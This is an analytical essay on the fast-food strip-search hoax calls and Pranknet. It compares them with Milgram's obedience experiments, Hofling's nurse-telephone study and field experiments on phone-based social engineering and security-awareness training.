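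A caller who keeps trying can also succeed eventually at any success rate above zero. He would need on average two attempts per success at a rate of 50 per cent, ten at 10 per cent and a hundred at 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a hundred independent calls would give him a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. This matters more when a machine can make the calls cheaply.

The conclusions people most often want to draw from the calls need more than this. "Most people would have done the same" requires a compliance rate above half, and the idea that the managers were typical of their trade requires at least something close to that. If only 1 per cent complied, they could be an unusual group, such as the most trusting, the most frightened, or a few who wanted to do what the caller suggested. An instinct to obey that the other 99 per cent resisted would not explain much about why these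 people complied, and the explanation would have to include whatever made them different.

The seventy successful calls cannot show whether the managers were foolish or ordinary, because the number of failed calls is unknown. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan claim that most people recognise most scams. That would be true of these calls if 10 per cent of them succeeded, but false if 80 per cent did.

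Even a reliable total would not show why some calls succeeded. Testing whether a caller got more compliance by posing as a police officer than as a regional manager would require a separate count of failures for each role. Separate counts would also be needed to test the effect of small towns, lone managers and collect calls. The first table lists features of successful calls only, so it can suggest what to test but cannot show what made the difference.

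### Pranknet and the gifted caller

Another reason to hesitate before generalising from the calls is that, although there were many intermediaries, there may have been only one caller, and he may have been exceptionally persuasive. A spokesman for Wendy's called him "very convincing and persuasive". ABC News knew of no reported hoax calls to fast-food restaurants between June 2004 and November 2006. That might mean that one man had stopped, but publicity and new training in the restaurant trade in spring 2004 could also explain the gap.

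Pranknet, an online community whose members made malicious phone calls while others listened and commented in a chat room, offers a partial test. The group was most active from about 2009 to 2011, and press reports linked it to nearly 60 incidents. Members posed as hotel receptionists, head-office managers and alarm company representatives, and mostly got people to damage property. In Conway, Arkansas, a caller posing as a sprinkler company representative got a hotel clerk to set off the fire alarm. In Omaha, a caller posing as a fire department employee got a hotel guest to break a sprinkler, and the water did $115,000 of damage.

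Several Pranknet members made successful calls. The Smoking Gun, a crime-reporting website that investigated the group in 2009, identified its leader and other prolific members, and courts later punished at least one of them. So one man's voice was not essential, at least for getting strangers to do odd and costly things. But the members were not independent of each other, because they could listen to one another's calls and learn what worked. An audience of 40 to 200 people might also contain only a handful who could make such calls successfully. Pranknet makes it less likely that success depended on a unique talent, but it doesn't show that anybody could have done it.

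Pranknet doesn't solve the problem of missing failures either. Members put recordings on YouTube when a call had caused enough havoc, so they were deliberately selecting for success. Some partial failures are still on record. In Baytown, Texas, a caller got an Arby's worker to set off the fire-suppression system, which cost about $4,600, but could not get anyone to break the windows. In Amarillo, a motel receptionist who received a call locked the door and called the police.

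Most of these incidents were also not hoax calls in the sense used here, because the listener was not acting against a third person. A guest who breaks a window because he thinks there is a gas leak is trying to protect himself, and would probably do the same if another guest told him about the leak. He is following what seems to be good advice, and whether the caller has a right to give orders makes little difference. The incident most like the restaurant searches took place in New Hampshire in February 2009, when a supposed head-office manager convinced three KFC employees that they had been in contact with a dangerous chemical and got them to undress outdoors. They humiliated themselves and each other, but they thought they were dealing with an emergency. The managers in the earlier restaurant searches did not have that excuse, because there was no apparent danger to anyone before the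 search.

### Whether the managers were victims or offenders

Officials differed widely in how they treated the people who had complied. The Massachusetts police, who saw the Wendy's managers as victims, charged none of them, although at least one faced a civil complaint. Victor Flaherty, the sergeant in West Bridgewater, thought the caller could be charged with rape, because the state's law covered a person who only directed the act. Flaherty may also have wanted the managers as witnesses, which would have been a practical reason to treat them gently.

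Sheriff Joseph Arpaio in Arizona was more willing to prosecute, and his investigators were considering a charge against the Fountain Hills manager. He found it "mind-boggling" that a responsible person would do such things because a stranger on the phone claimed to be a policeman. Claude Arnold, a police lieutenant in Panama City, was also baffled, and his department arrested the Winn-Dixie assistant manager on charges of false imprisonment and lewd behaviour.

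Legal outcomes elsewhere were just as uneven. A Burger King manager in Odessa, Texas, paid a $500 fine for illegal restraint. Prosecutors in Rapid City charged the Hardee's manager with kidnapping and second-degree rape, but he was acquitted. In *A prank call leads to a 2-hour strip-search at a fast-food restaurant*, the podcaster Leiva later interviewed him about why he had obeyed. The managers' conduct explains some of the unevenness, since the allegations in Rapid City went well beyond a search. But the Massachusetts managers and the one in Odessa had all made an employee undress on a caller's orders, and only the one in Odessa was fined.

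At least one of the people searched took a view close to Flaherty's. In the Georgia Taco Bell case, the employee told the court that she believed her manager had not been part of the hoax and had taken no pleasure in it. She sued the company because he was her supervisor. Some intermediaries may have used the order as permission for something they already wanted to do, a suspicion that is hard to dismiss in Nix's case. The employee's testimony is evidence against it for her manager, and she had little reason to be generous to him.

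People in the restaurant trade disagreed with Arpaio about the managers' intelligence. Milford Prewitt, an editor at Nation's Restaurant News, told CBS News that the managers were among the smartest and most cautious people in food service, and that he could not understand why they fell for it. Craig Annunziata, a lawyer who had defended about 20 franchise owners in hoax lawsuits, thought it was human nature to want to help a police officer or a superior. Prewitt wrote for these managers and Annunziata defended their employers, so both had reasons to be kind. The number of managers who hung up would have been a better guide than these opinions. Arpaio's description of the managers as ignorant would be much easier to defend if one in a hundred complied than if half did.

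## Laboratory obedience when the authority is out of the room

Researchers who run laboratory studies know how many participants refused to obey, but nobody knows how many people refused the hoax callers. The most famous obedience studies are those the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. About 65 per cent of his participants followed orders to give a stranger what seemed to be dangerous electric shocks when the man giving the orders was in the room with them. Most refused to go to the end when he left the room, which is closer to what happened in the restaurants. Popular accounts often describe the hoax as a real-life version of Milgram's studies, but people who make this comparison usually have the 65 per cent result in mind.

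### Milgram's procedure

Milgram told volunteers that he was studying how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer met an actor posing as another volunteer, and a rigged draw always made the actor the learner and the volunteer the teacher. An experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached electrodes to him. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and pressed a switch to punish each mistake, moving up one switch every time. The shock machine had 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" (Milgram, 1963). The only real shock was a 45-volt sample given to the teacher.

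Gibson (2019) describes a standard session in *The Obedience Experiments*. The learner began to yelp at 75 volts and demanded to be let out after 150. He stopped answering after 300 volts and made no sound from 345, so the teacher might well have thought he was unconscious. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prompts to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended when the teacher defied the fourth prompt or gave the 450-volt shock a third time. Milgram counted people as obedient only if they reached 450 volts.

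Like the restaurant managers, the teacher was an intermediary whose behaviour outsiders found hard to believe. According to *Obedience to Authority*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, a group of psychiatrists predicted that fewer than 1 per cent of participants would give the maximum shock. Their mistake is a reason to discount the bafflement of Sheriff Joseph Arpaio and others at the managers' conduct, because people are evidently bad at guessing what others will do under orders.

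### The two conditions with an absent scientist

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, used his archive at Yale to combine the results of 21 of them, with 740 participants. They left out two versions in which giving the maximum shock meant disobeying the experimenter. Across the 21, 43.6 per cent of participants gave the maximum shock. In the standard version, "Voice feedback", 25 of 40 did, compared with 9 of 40 in "No experimenter" and 15 of 40 in "Authority from afar".

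In the usual account, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. This comes from Milgram's 1974 book, which reports that 9 of 40 participants obeyed in the telephone condition. The matching figure identifies this as the "No experimenter" condition, so that was the condition with live orders. Haslam and colleagues instead say that the experimenter said he had to leave, told the teacher to continue alone and left a telephone number. Both descriptions can be true if the two men spoke by telephone during the session, as Milgram's remarks about their conversations suggest. But the experimenter may then have been off the line for much of the session, which would make the condition a weaker test of live orders than the usual account implies.

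In the archive-based description of "Authority from afar", the experimenter left recorded instructions instead of giving live orders. More people obeyed the recording than obeyed orders by telephone, though with 40 people in each condition, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The result still has some bearing on the inference from the hoax calls to AI, because 15 people gave the maximum shock on instructions from a machine that could not answer them. However, they had met the scientist who left the recording and knew whose orders they were following.

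Milgram also found that some people in the telephone condition only pretended to comply. Several gave weaker shocks than the experimenter ordered and did not tell him. Some assured him that they were moving up the scale while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Milgram had seen nobody do this with the experimenter in the room. A restaurant manager could have deceived the hoax caller in the same way, by describing a search that never took place. Nobody would have had reason to complain, so such a call would be missing from the police files, as would calls that ended in a refusal.

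In some sessions, the experimenter returned to the room after a participant had refused his telephoned orders, and he could often get that person to go further. The hoax caller could never appear in person, so he had to rely on his voice.

### How much the distance mattered

Haslam and colleagues classed four conditions as distant because the experimenter left during the session. In these four, 33 per cent of participants gave the maximum shock, compared with 46 per cent in the other 17. This comparison probably understates the effect of distance, because Milgram had discouraged obedience in other ways in many of the 17. In one of them, two other teachers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. Obedience fell from 62.5 per cent in the standard version to 30 per cent in the telephone and recording conditions combined.

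To separate the influences, Haslam and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a situation changes the odds of an outcome when the other features stay the same. The odds of obedience are the number of people who obeyed divided by the number who did not, so if 25 out of 40 people obey, the odds are 25 to 15, or 1.67. The coefficient for distance was B = −1.14. The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale, so the odds ratio is e^−1.14, or about 0.32. Other things being equal, the experimenter's absence cut the odds of full obedience to about a third. The standard error of 0.38 gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.15 to 0.67 for the odds ratio, so the true effect could be much larger or fairly modest.

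Two of the four distant conditions also replaced the scientist with a peer. In "Teacher in charge", an apparent fellow volunteer took over choosing the shocks, and 11 of 20 participants went to the maximum. In "Peer authority", the fellow volunteer only suggested shock levels, and 4 of 20 participants went to the maximum. These conditions are poor models of a telephone call because the person proposing the shocks was in the room. Haslam and colleagues used a separate coefficient for the effect of a peer, so their estimate for distance depends mainly on the telephone and recording conditions. They estimated that peers got more obedience than scientists, the opposite of what they expected, and warned that this result might be unreliable.

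The restaurants also differed from all four conditions in that the manager was in the same room as the person being harmed. Milgram's closest match is the "Touch" condition, in which the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate. With the experimenter present, 12 of 40 participants gave the maximum shock, which is odds of 12 to 28, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.32 to adjust for the experimenter's absence gives odds of about 0.14, or a compliance rate of about 12 per cent.

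This is a rough extrapolation, since no condition tested it. It assumes that the experimenter's absence has the same proportional effect whether the learner is behind a wall or within reach. Even if it does, the uncertainty in the distance coefficient alone would allow a rate from about 6 to 22 per cent. The hoax record is compatible with a rate this low. At 12 per cent, a caller would get 70 people to comply by giving orders to about 580, which is roughly one person a week for ten years.

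### An experiment with the victim in the room and the authority outside

The Polish psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb tested an arrangement that Milgram never did, in which the teacher and learner sat together while the experimenter was in another room. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes the experiment. They randomly assigned 160 people to four seating arrangements, with 40 in each. This is a stronger design than Milgram's, because he compared conditions he had run at different times. For ethical reasons, they stopped each session once the participant had pressed the tenth switch, marked 150 volts.

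With the experimenter in the room, 69 of 80 participants obeyed every order, compared with 59 of 80 when he was elsewhere. His absence cut the odds of full obedience by a little more than half. The learner's presence reduced obedience, with 57 of 80 participants obeying when he was in the room and 70 of 80 when he was behind a wall.

These totals also imply that between about 19 and 29 of 40 participants obeyed in the arrangement most like a hoax call, with the learner beside the participant and the experimenter next door. The range follows from the fact that no group had more than 40 people, and it is approximate because the published totals disagree by one person. A rate of 48 to 73 per cent is far above the 12 per cent estimate, but the two measure different things. The Polish sessions ended at the 150-volt shock, after which the learner in Milgram's script first demanded to be let out.

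Doliński and Grzyb think that participants must choose between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, and that they tend to spare the one who is physically present. On this account, the hoax caller was in the worst position to be obeyed, because he was far away and the person he wanted to harm was standing in front of the manager.

The managers usually knew that person too, which should have made compliance even less likely. In a condition Milgram never published, the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher, and only 3 of 20 teachers went to the maximum. Coworkers are not usually that close, but a much weaker bond may be enough. In Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority*, Grzyb described 15 variations of the experiment with about 700 people in total. He said the best way to reduce obedience was to create a sense of community between teacher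 and learner, which the researchers did with a questionnaire of eight statements.

### Doubts about the shocks and the script

Many participants may not have believed that they were hurting anyone. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that the set-up gave participants clues about how Milgram wanted them to behave. Don Mixon, another critic, thought participants couldn't be sure, because they heard screams while a calm expert told them all was well. Russell (2014), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition*, reports Mixon's best evidence, that everybody disobeyed in the three conditions where it was clearest that the learner would be hurt. Russell also describes an interview with a man who had given his friend the maximum shock. The man told Milgram that he would have refused to shoot his friend, but had reasoned that the researchers would not risk seriously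 injuring anyone.

Other participants acted as if the shocks might be real. Some secretly stressed the correct answers to help the learner, which would be pointless if they were sure he was safe. One told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks but still refused to go on because he couldn't take the chance. The experimenter replied that if he didn't believe in the shocks, he might as well finish the test.

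That reply was not one of the four prompts. Haslam and colleagues point out that the experimenter often went beyond them, as tape recordings show, so the standard version measured obedience to an experimenter who improvised. If he pushed harder in some conditions than in others, this could account for part of the difference between them. His improvising also makes him more like the hoax caller, who could change his approach when a manager hesitated.

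If many participants privately doubted that the shocks were real, Milgram's rates probably overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone. The managers had less reason to doubt the harm, because they could see the employee's distress. They could still have thought the search was lawful, but not that the employee was acting.

### The agentic state

Milgram explained his results with what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. In some conditions, Milgram asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the shocks between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Participants who had defied the experimenter were more likely than obedient ones to take the largest share themselves, and they put less on the learner. According to W. W. Norton's chapter,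 many participants asked who was responsible, and their stress fell considerably when the experimenter said that he was.

The ratings are weak evidence of cause because participants gave them after the session, when those who had gone to 450 volts had a reason to blame someone else. The main objection to the theory is that obedient participants plainly still cared. In the open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*, Uzelac and Yang point to the trembling, the nervous laughter and the secret help for the learner. Milgram answered that such people had only partly entered the agentic state. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both calm and distressed participants would fit it.

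In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski note that Milgram's "teacher" only checked answers, and report that participants can be less obedient when they actually teach the learner. People with a purpose of their own may be slower to become someone else's instrument, which would fit the theory. But teaching also creates a bond with the learner, which could reduce obedience without changing the participant's sense of responsibility.

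If the theory applies to the hoax calls, managers went on because they thought the officer would answer for the search. This fits Walter Nix's claim that the caller controlled his mind. But the theory has to explain why the agentic state could last for hours in Mount Washington when most people in Milgram's telephone condition broke off. In an early paper quoted by Gibson, Milgram suggested that authority might act like "fields of force, diminishing in effectiveness with increasing psychological distance". Even from several hundred miles away, a caller who never stopped talking may have been psychologically closer to the manager than Milgram's absent experimenter was to his participants.

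### Engaged followership

Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam (not Nick Haslam, who led the 2014 synthesis) and Joanne Smith proposed in 2012 that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in his scientific work. They called this engaged followership. They had social psychologists and students judge how strongly a teacher in each of 15 conditions would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. Obedience was higher in conditions where the judges expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more identification with the learner.

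The wording of the prompts also provides evidence. Uzelac and Yang describe a 2014 experiment by Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney in which prompts that appealed to science predicted that people would continue with an unpleasant task, while prompts that sounded like orders did not. In a 2011 study, Jerry Burger and colleagues found that participants were less likely to comply as the prompts became more forceful. But the most forceful prompt comes last and so reaches only people who have already resisted the other three, which makes this second finding less convincing.

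The ratings also have a weakness, because the judges were guessing at the feelings of people they had never met. And if belief in science were the main cause of obedience, obedience should depend heavily on whether the experiment looked like serious science. Milgram tested this by moving the experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where 19 of 40 participants still went to the maximum shock. In their synthesis, Nick Haslam and his colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting's status. Uzelac and Yang cite that synthesis as showing that the legitimacy of the science mattered most, but its largest coefficient was for explicit orders. When nobody directed participants to increase the shocks, 12 per cent went to the maximum, compared with 49 per cent when somebody did. Supporters of engaged followership could reply that a willing helper also needs to know what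 the scientist wants.

On this account, the restaurant managers complied because they thought they were helping the police catch a thief, which they saw as a good cause. This fits an employer that trained its staff to cooperate with the police, and it explains how a conscientious manager could be at greater risk than a careless one. It fits the Applebee's case in Salt Lake County less well, because the caller there threatened to arrest the staff, and people who fear arrest can comply without believing in the caller's cause.

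### Commitment through escalation

Milgram's participants began with a shock of 15 volts, which hardly anyone would refuse to give, and each later shock was only 15 volts stronger. Anyone who refused at 195 volts had to explain to himself why 180 had been acceptable. The psychologist S. J. Gilbert pointed this out in 1981, and Milgram had already listed the gradual steps among the forces that kept people obeying.

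The best evidence is the pattern of refusals. According to W. W. Norton's chapter, four out of five of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts never stopped. Burger relied on this pattern when he ended his 2009 replication at 150 volts. In his study, 70 per cent of participants were willing to continue after the learner's protest, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. But the people who went past 150 volts may have been more obedient from the start, in which case their earlier steps explain little. The crucial point, 150 volts, was also when the learner first asked to be released, which suggests participants were responding to him as well as to the size of the steps.

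The gradual increase in shocks cannot explain the effect of the experimenter's distance, because the steps were the same in the standard version and the telephone condition. Small steps also took few participants to the maximum when no authority ordered them. In "Group choice", where two actors posing as fellow teachers kept proposing higher shocks and the participant could hold the level down, only 7 of 40 went to the maximum. No condition began near the top of the scale, so Milgram did not measure how many people would have given a severe shock straight away.

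The hoax caller's orders also escalated, but gradual steps cannot explain why Nix complied, since he joined the call late. Escalation has a different implication for the inference to AI than the agentic state and engaged followership, which both require the manager to accept the caller as an authority. If escalation was the main cause of compliance, anyone who could get a manager to take a small first step might have got that manager to follow much more extreme orders, and the claim to be a police officer would have mattered mainly at the beginning.

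### The hoax as a "real-life Milgram experiment"

The hoax resembles Milgram's experiment in one important respect. In both, an authority gave people increasingly serious orders and, without physical force, got them to harm somebody they had no wish to hurt. But calling the hoax a real-life Milgram experiment usually invites listeners to apply the 65 per cent figure to the managers, and the two situations differ too much for that.

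| | Standard session | Telephone condition | Hoax calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the authority | In the same room | By telephone, perhaps only at times | On the line throughout, sometimes for hours |
| Earlier meeting with the authority | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person harmed | A stranger behind a wall | A stranger behind a wall | Usually a coworker, in the same room |
| Claimed power to punish a refusal | None | None | Arrest |
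| Complied to the end | 25 of 40 | 9 of 40 | Unknown |

Some of these differences probably helped the hoax caller. He stayed on the line, so managers had little chance to think or to speak to anyone else, whereas Milgram's absent experimenter left people alone with the machine. He also gave explicit orders, which affected obedience in Milgram's conditions more than any other feature Haslam and colleagues measured.

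The caller's claim to legal power is harder to compare with Milgram's experiments, because a scientist has no such power. A participant who walked out on Milgram risked an awkward moment and could keep the payment he had already received, whereas a manager who refused a police officer might expect to be arrested. Fear of punishment, which Milgram's experiments were not designed to measure, could therefore explain some of the managers' compliance.

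The claim also changed how refusing seemed to affect the victim. Milgram's teachers knew the learner would be better off if they stopped. In Mount Washington, the caller said the alternative to the office search was an arrest and a search at the police station, so Donna Summers could have thought she was sparing Louise Ogborn something worse. A manager who believed this would not have faced the conflict between obedience and kindness that made Milgram's participants tremble.

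The caller had these advantages, but he also had to overcome the presence of a distressed colleague, which the laboratory results suggest should have made obedience much less likely. Milgram never gave his experimenter the power of arrest or tested a call that lasted for hours, so his conditions don't show which influence was stronger. The 12 per cent estimate could therefore be too low or too high for the restaurants.

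Milgram also never tested an unverified authority on the telephone. His participants had gone to the laboratory by appointment and met the experimenter before he left, so they had good reason to think the man on the line was a scientist. The hoax caller and the supposed doctor who rang nurses in the hospital studies had to establish who they were over the telephone.

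## Field experiments with orders given by telephone

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment that was much closer to a hoax call than any of Milgram's. A stranger telephoned nurses at work, claimed to be a doctor and ordered them to do something that could have harmed a patient. The researchers placed every call themselves, so they knew how many nurses refused, and only one of 22 did. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977, 16 of 18 nurses did not comply. The refusal rate among restaurant managers could be near either figure, depending on which features of the two experiments the hoax calls shared.

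### The unknown doctor

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, the caller rang nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and introduced himself as Dr Smith. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of Astroten, a harmless placebo that the researchers had invented. He said that he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The nurses had reason to refuse, because the label gave 10 mg as the maximum daily dose, hospital rules forbade them to give medication on a telephoned instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and none of them had met Dr Smith.

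A hidden observer ended the trial when the nurse approached the patient with the drug, began to contact another professional, or reached a ten-minute limit. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug, so at most one could have tried to check the order with someone else first. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of this group were students, and none had an impatient doctor on the line, so the comparison doesn't measure how badly nurses misjudge themselves. It is still a reason to give little weight to anyone's certainty that they would have hung up on the hoax caller. Knowing about the research may not do much to correct that certainty. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults predicted less obedience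 in Milgram's experiment than he had found, and less for themselves than for others. Telling half of them the true figure did not significantly change their predictions for themselves.

The 95 per cent rate does not measure how many nurses would knowingly give an overdose, because about half of the 21 said in interviews shortly after the calls that they had not noticed the dose was too high. They made a mistake while following what they took for an ordinary order. The others, about ten nurses, had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. Only they resemble a manager who senses that an order is wrong and carries it out anyway, and even they had a reason to think that no harm would follow.

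Distance seems to have reduced obedience to this caller very little. Haslam and colleagues found that distance reduced obedience in Milgram's studies, but his volunteers had begun with a scientist beside them and then watched him leave. Hofling's nurses told the interviewers that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused, so the rule against telephone orders had probably stopped working as a warning. The nurses also had only one order to follow, which gave them fewer occasions to stop than a volunteer facing 30 switches.

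### The same order with a familiar drug

Rank and Jacobson changed three features of Hofling's experiment. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses prepared to give the overdose. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this rate is wide, from about 1 to 35 per cent, but even its upper end is far below Hofling's result.

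The experiment cannot separate the effects of the three changes. The doctor's name is the least likely explanation, because a familiar name should make a caller more believable. It could have made the caller less believable, however, if nurses knew how the real doctor spoke or what he usually prescribed.

The familiar drug is a better candidate, and Hofling's interviews suggest how familiarity might have mattered. About ten of his nurses noticed that the dose was excessive and went ahead anyway. They had never heard of Astroten, so they had only the label to set against a doctor's word. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does to a patient can judge the order for herself. Rank and Jacobson similarly concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can interact naturally with each other will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it.

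Colleagues do not reliably stop a bad order, although a second opinion could certainly have helped, as that conclusion suggests. In 2020, Delaloye and colleagues published a simulation in which an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 hospital teams a wrong drug order during a child's resuscitation. Exactly half of the teams followed it, although every member had colleagues to consult. The teams that complied tended to have members who were poor at challenging each other and a senior physician who behaved more hierarchically. The order did not come by telephone and the patient was not real, but the result fits the restaurant cases in which the search went on with several employees present.

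The two nurse experiments were also eleven years apart, and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors by the second. Nobody has since repeated Hofling's telephone order on real wards while changing one feature at a time, so how much the drug and the colleagues each mattered is still a matter of judgment. The drug probably mattered more, because a nurse who saw nothing wrong with an order would have had little reason to consult anyone about it.

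### What nurses remembered about obeying and refusing

Surveys are another way to study why nurses obey. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses and asked each to recall the most recent time she had carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a doctor. This design can show how the two kinds of incident differed, but it cannot produce a compliance rate, because each nurse was asked about only her latest case.

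The nurses who had obeyed and those who had refused did not differ significantly in demographics or in the circumstances they described. They did differ in whom they held responsible for possible harm to the patient, in the direction predicted by Milgram's theory of the agentic state. These answers have the same weakness as the ratings Milgram collected, because the nurses gave them after the event.

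The finding about circumstances may be compatible with the two telephone experiments, even though compliance in those fell from 95 to 11 per cent when circumstances changed. Krackow and Blass asked only about orders that the nurse had recognised as inappropriate, which excludes people like the half of Hofling's compliant nurses who had noticed nothing wrong. A questionnaire about hundreds of different incidents could also easily miss the effect of something as specific as knowing the drug.

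Both groups regarded doctors' power mainly as legitimate authority. This is a problem for the claim that the managers obeyed because they believed in the caller's authority. The nurses who refused also believed in the doctor's authority, and they presumably did not doubt his identity. Such a belief may be necessary for obedience in the strict sense, but it does not explain why only some of the people who hold it obey.

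### Deceptive calls to office staff

Later researchers have mostly studied calls in which complying puts the listener or their employer at risk. For *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students in their early twenties telephone 48 academic staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The caller claimed that the staff member's computer was sending out spam and asked them to install a program to fix it. Of the 26 people in the comparison group, 12 installed it.

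There is little reason to call this compliance obedience, because the caller offered to help with a technical problem and had no obvious right to give a researcher orders. There was also no third person in the room to object. The rate of 46 per cent is therefore better evidence of how readily people accept expert help from a stranger than of what they would do to somebody else on his instructions. It does show that educated people will act on an unverified claim, which counts against the idea that the restaurant managers must have been unusually ignorant.

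Some staff had received a leaflet on how telephone scams work and a card holder reminding them to beware of scams, verify requests and report incidents. Among people who remembered receiving this warning one week before the call, 1 of 11 installed the program. Among those who had received it two weeks before, 6 of 11 did, which is no better than the comparison group.

The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) gives a single compliance figure of 40 per cent for a fake telephone call, which matches the 19 of 48 people who complied in this experiment. The 48 included both warned and unwarned staff, so 46 per cent is the better estimate for someone with no recent warning.

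The fall to 1 in 11 is less certain than it looks. Bullée and colleagues counted people who could not recall the warning as part of the comparison group. They had meant to warn two-thirds of the staff, or about 32 of the 48, but only 22 are in the warned groups, so perhaps ten people had received the leaflet and forgotten it. Leaving them out removes the least attentive people from the warned groups and probably makes the warning look more effective than it was. If five of the ten were in the one-week group and complied at the same rate as the comparison group, about 21 per cent of everyone warned a week earlier would have installed the program, which would still be a useful reduction.

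The groups were also very small. The paper reports a 3 per cent probability that chance would produce such a large difference between the one-week and comparison groups. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives nearly 6 per cent, and about the same for the difference between the one-week and two-week groups. The researchers gave the warning to whole departments at once, so one unusually careful department could have affected the result.

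Forgetting the leaflet cannot fully explain the decline over two weeks. All 11 people in the two-week group remembered receiving it, but more than half still complied. Those who complied may have forgotten what it told them to do, or remembered but failed to connect it with the friendly caller. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the material was too abstract to come to mind during a call.

### How long a warning lasts

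If a warning wears off in two weeks, a line in McDonald's operations manual, or one voicemail months before the call, might have made little difference to Donna Summers even if she had received it. But the Twente leaflet covered scams in general, whereas a restaurant could have warned its managers that a man posing as a policeman was phoning restaurants and asking for strip searches. A manager who had heard that would probably recognise the call long afterwards. No experiment has tested a warning that specific, so the Kentucky court's view that warnings would have stopped the hoax is still plausible.

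People can fall for a scam call even when they have been warned to expect one. In a study by Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, live callers tried 27 scripts on 186 people at a university. To obtain informed consent, the researchers had told every participant that a scam call would come within three months, but not what the caller would say. A large fraction still fell for it. Harris and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people feel they must respond quickly, without the time to think that an email allows.

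Warnings can also work against requests made in person. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, an earlier study from the same group at Twente, visitors went to the offices of 118 employees and asked for their keys. A leaflet and a reminder significantly reduced the number who handed them over. In *Psychological manipulation*, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullée concludes that one round of training is not enough, but that repeating the same message over and over does not work either.

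The larger recent trials of staff training have used phishing emails, which pose as legitimate messages to get people to click a link or give up a password, and the results are discouraging. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* describes an eight-month trial with ten types of email, in which training embedded in the exercise reduced the likelihood of clicking a phishing link by only 2 per cent. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about updating an Outlook password caught 1.82 per cent of recipients, and another caught 30.8 per cent.

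Ten per cent of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth more than half had clicked at least once. Repeated attempts alone could explain this increase, even if employees were not becoming more careless. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of clicking every month, 57 per cent would have clicked at least once after eight months. A hoax caller who rang the same restaurants repeatedly would also have been more likely to succeed at least once.

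Other studies of training have found more benefit. A student thesis, *Effectiveness of social engineering interventions over time*, pooled experiments from 2015 to 2021 and found an average effect of about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call medium. Part of the gap could be because many experiments test people soon after training, when the Twente results suggest it works best.

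The kind of training may also matter. According to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Jensen and colleagues trained some of 355 students and staff in mindfulness and sent out a phishing email ten days later. Fewer people fell for it in the mindfulness group than in the groups that had learned further rules or received no training. This gives some support to Schneier and Raghavan's idea of an interruption reflex, because the training taught people to pause and think, though an email leaves more room for that than a call does.

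Recent evidence about calls is weaker. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people watched a video of a call in which a false prosecutor accused the listener of involvement in a crime, and some received warnings from an AI system as they watched. This scenario is closer to the hoax calls than fake technical support is, but the participants were not on the call themselves, so they could not obey the caller or hang up. Keepnet, which sells security training and so has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that 6.5 per cent of employees disclosed sensitive information in its practice calls in 2024. Its clients' staff may have been expecting a test. Still, its figure is a reason not to treat the 46 per cent at Twente, from one building a decade ago, as the normal rate for office workers today. Trials of automated callers have also found that a substantial minority of people disclose information.

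### The untested call-back check

The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) recommends calling back to verify a caller, but warns against redialling the number that called, because a scammer can fake it. The 2019 study *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* found faked caller identification highly effective. The department also mentions attackers who pose as employees and ask a help desk to reset their passwords. A help-desk worker who agrees is a kind of intermediary, since the real employee's account is at stake, but the caller is asking for a service rather than giving an order.

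None of the telephone experiments described here measured how much a call-back check helps. To measure this, researchers would have to compare a group told to ring back with a group given no such instruction. The Twente card included an instruction to verify requests, but the paper reports only who installed the program, so a person who became suspicious and hung up would count the same as one who rang the computer department.

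A check would have exposed the hoax caller, but getting people to make one is the harder problem. Almost none of Hofling's nurses checked, and a manager who doesn't doubt the caller has no more reason to ring the police station than the nurses had to ring the psychiatry department. A workplace could avoid this problem by requiring the check every time, whether or not the caller seems genuine.

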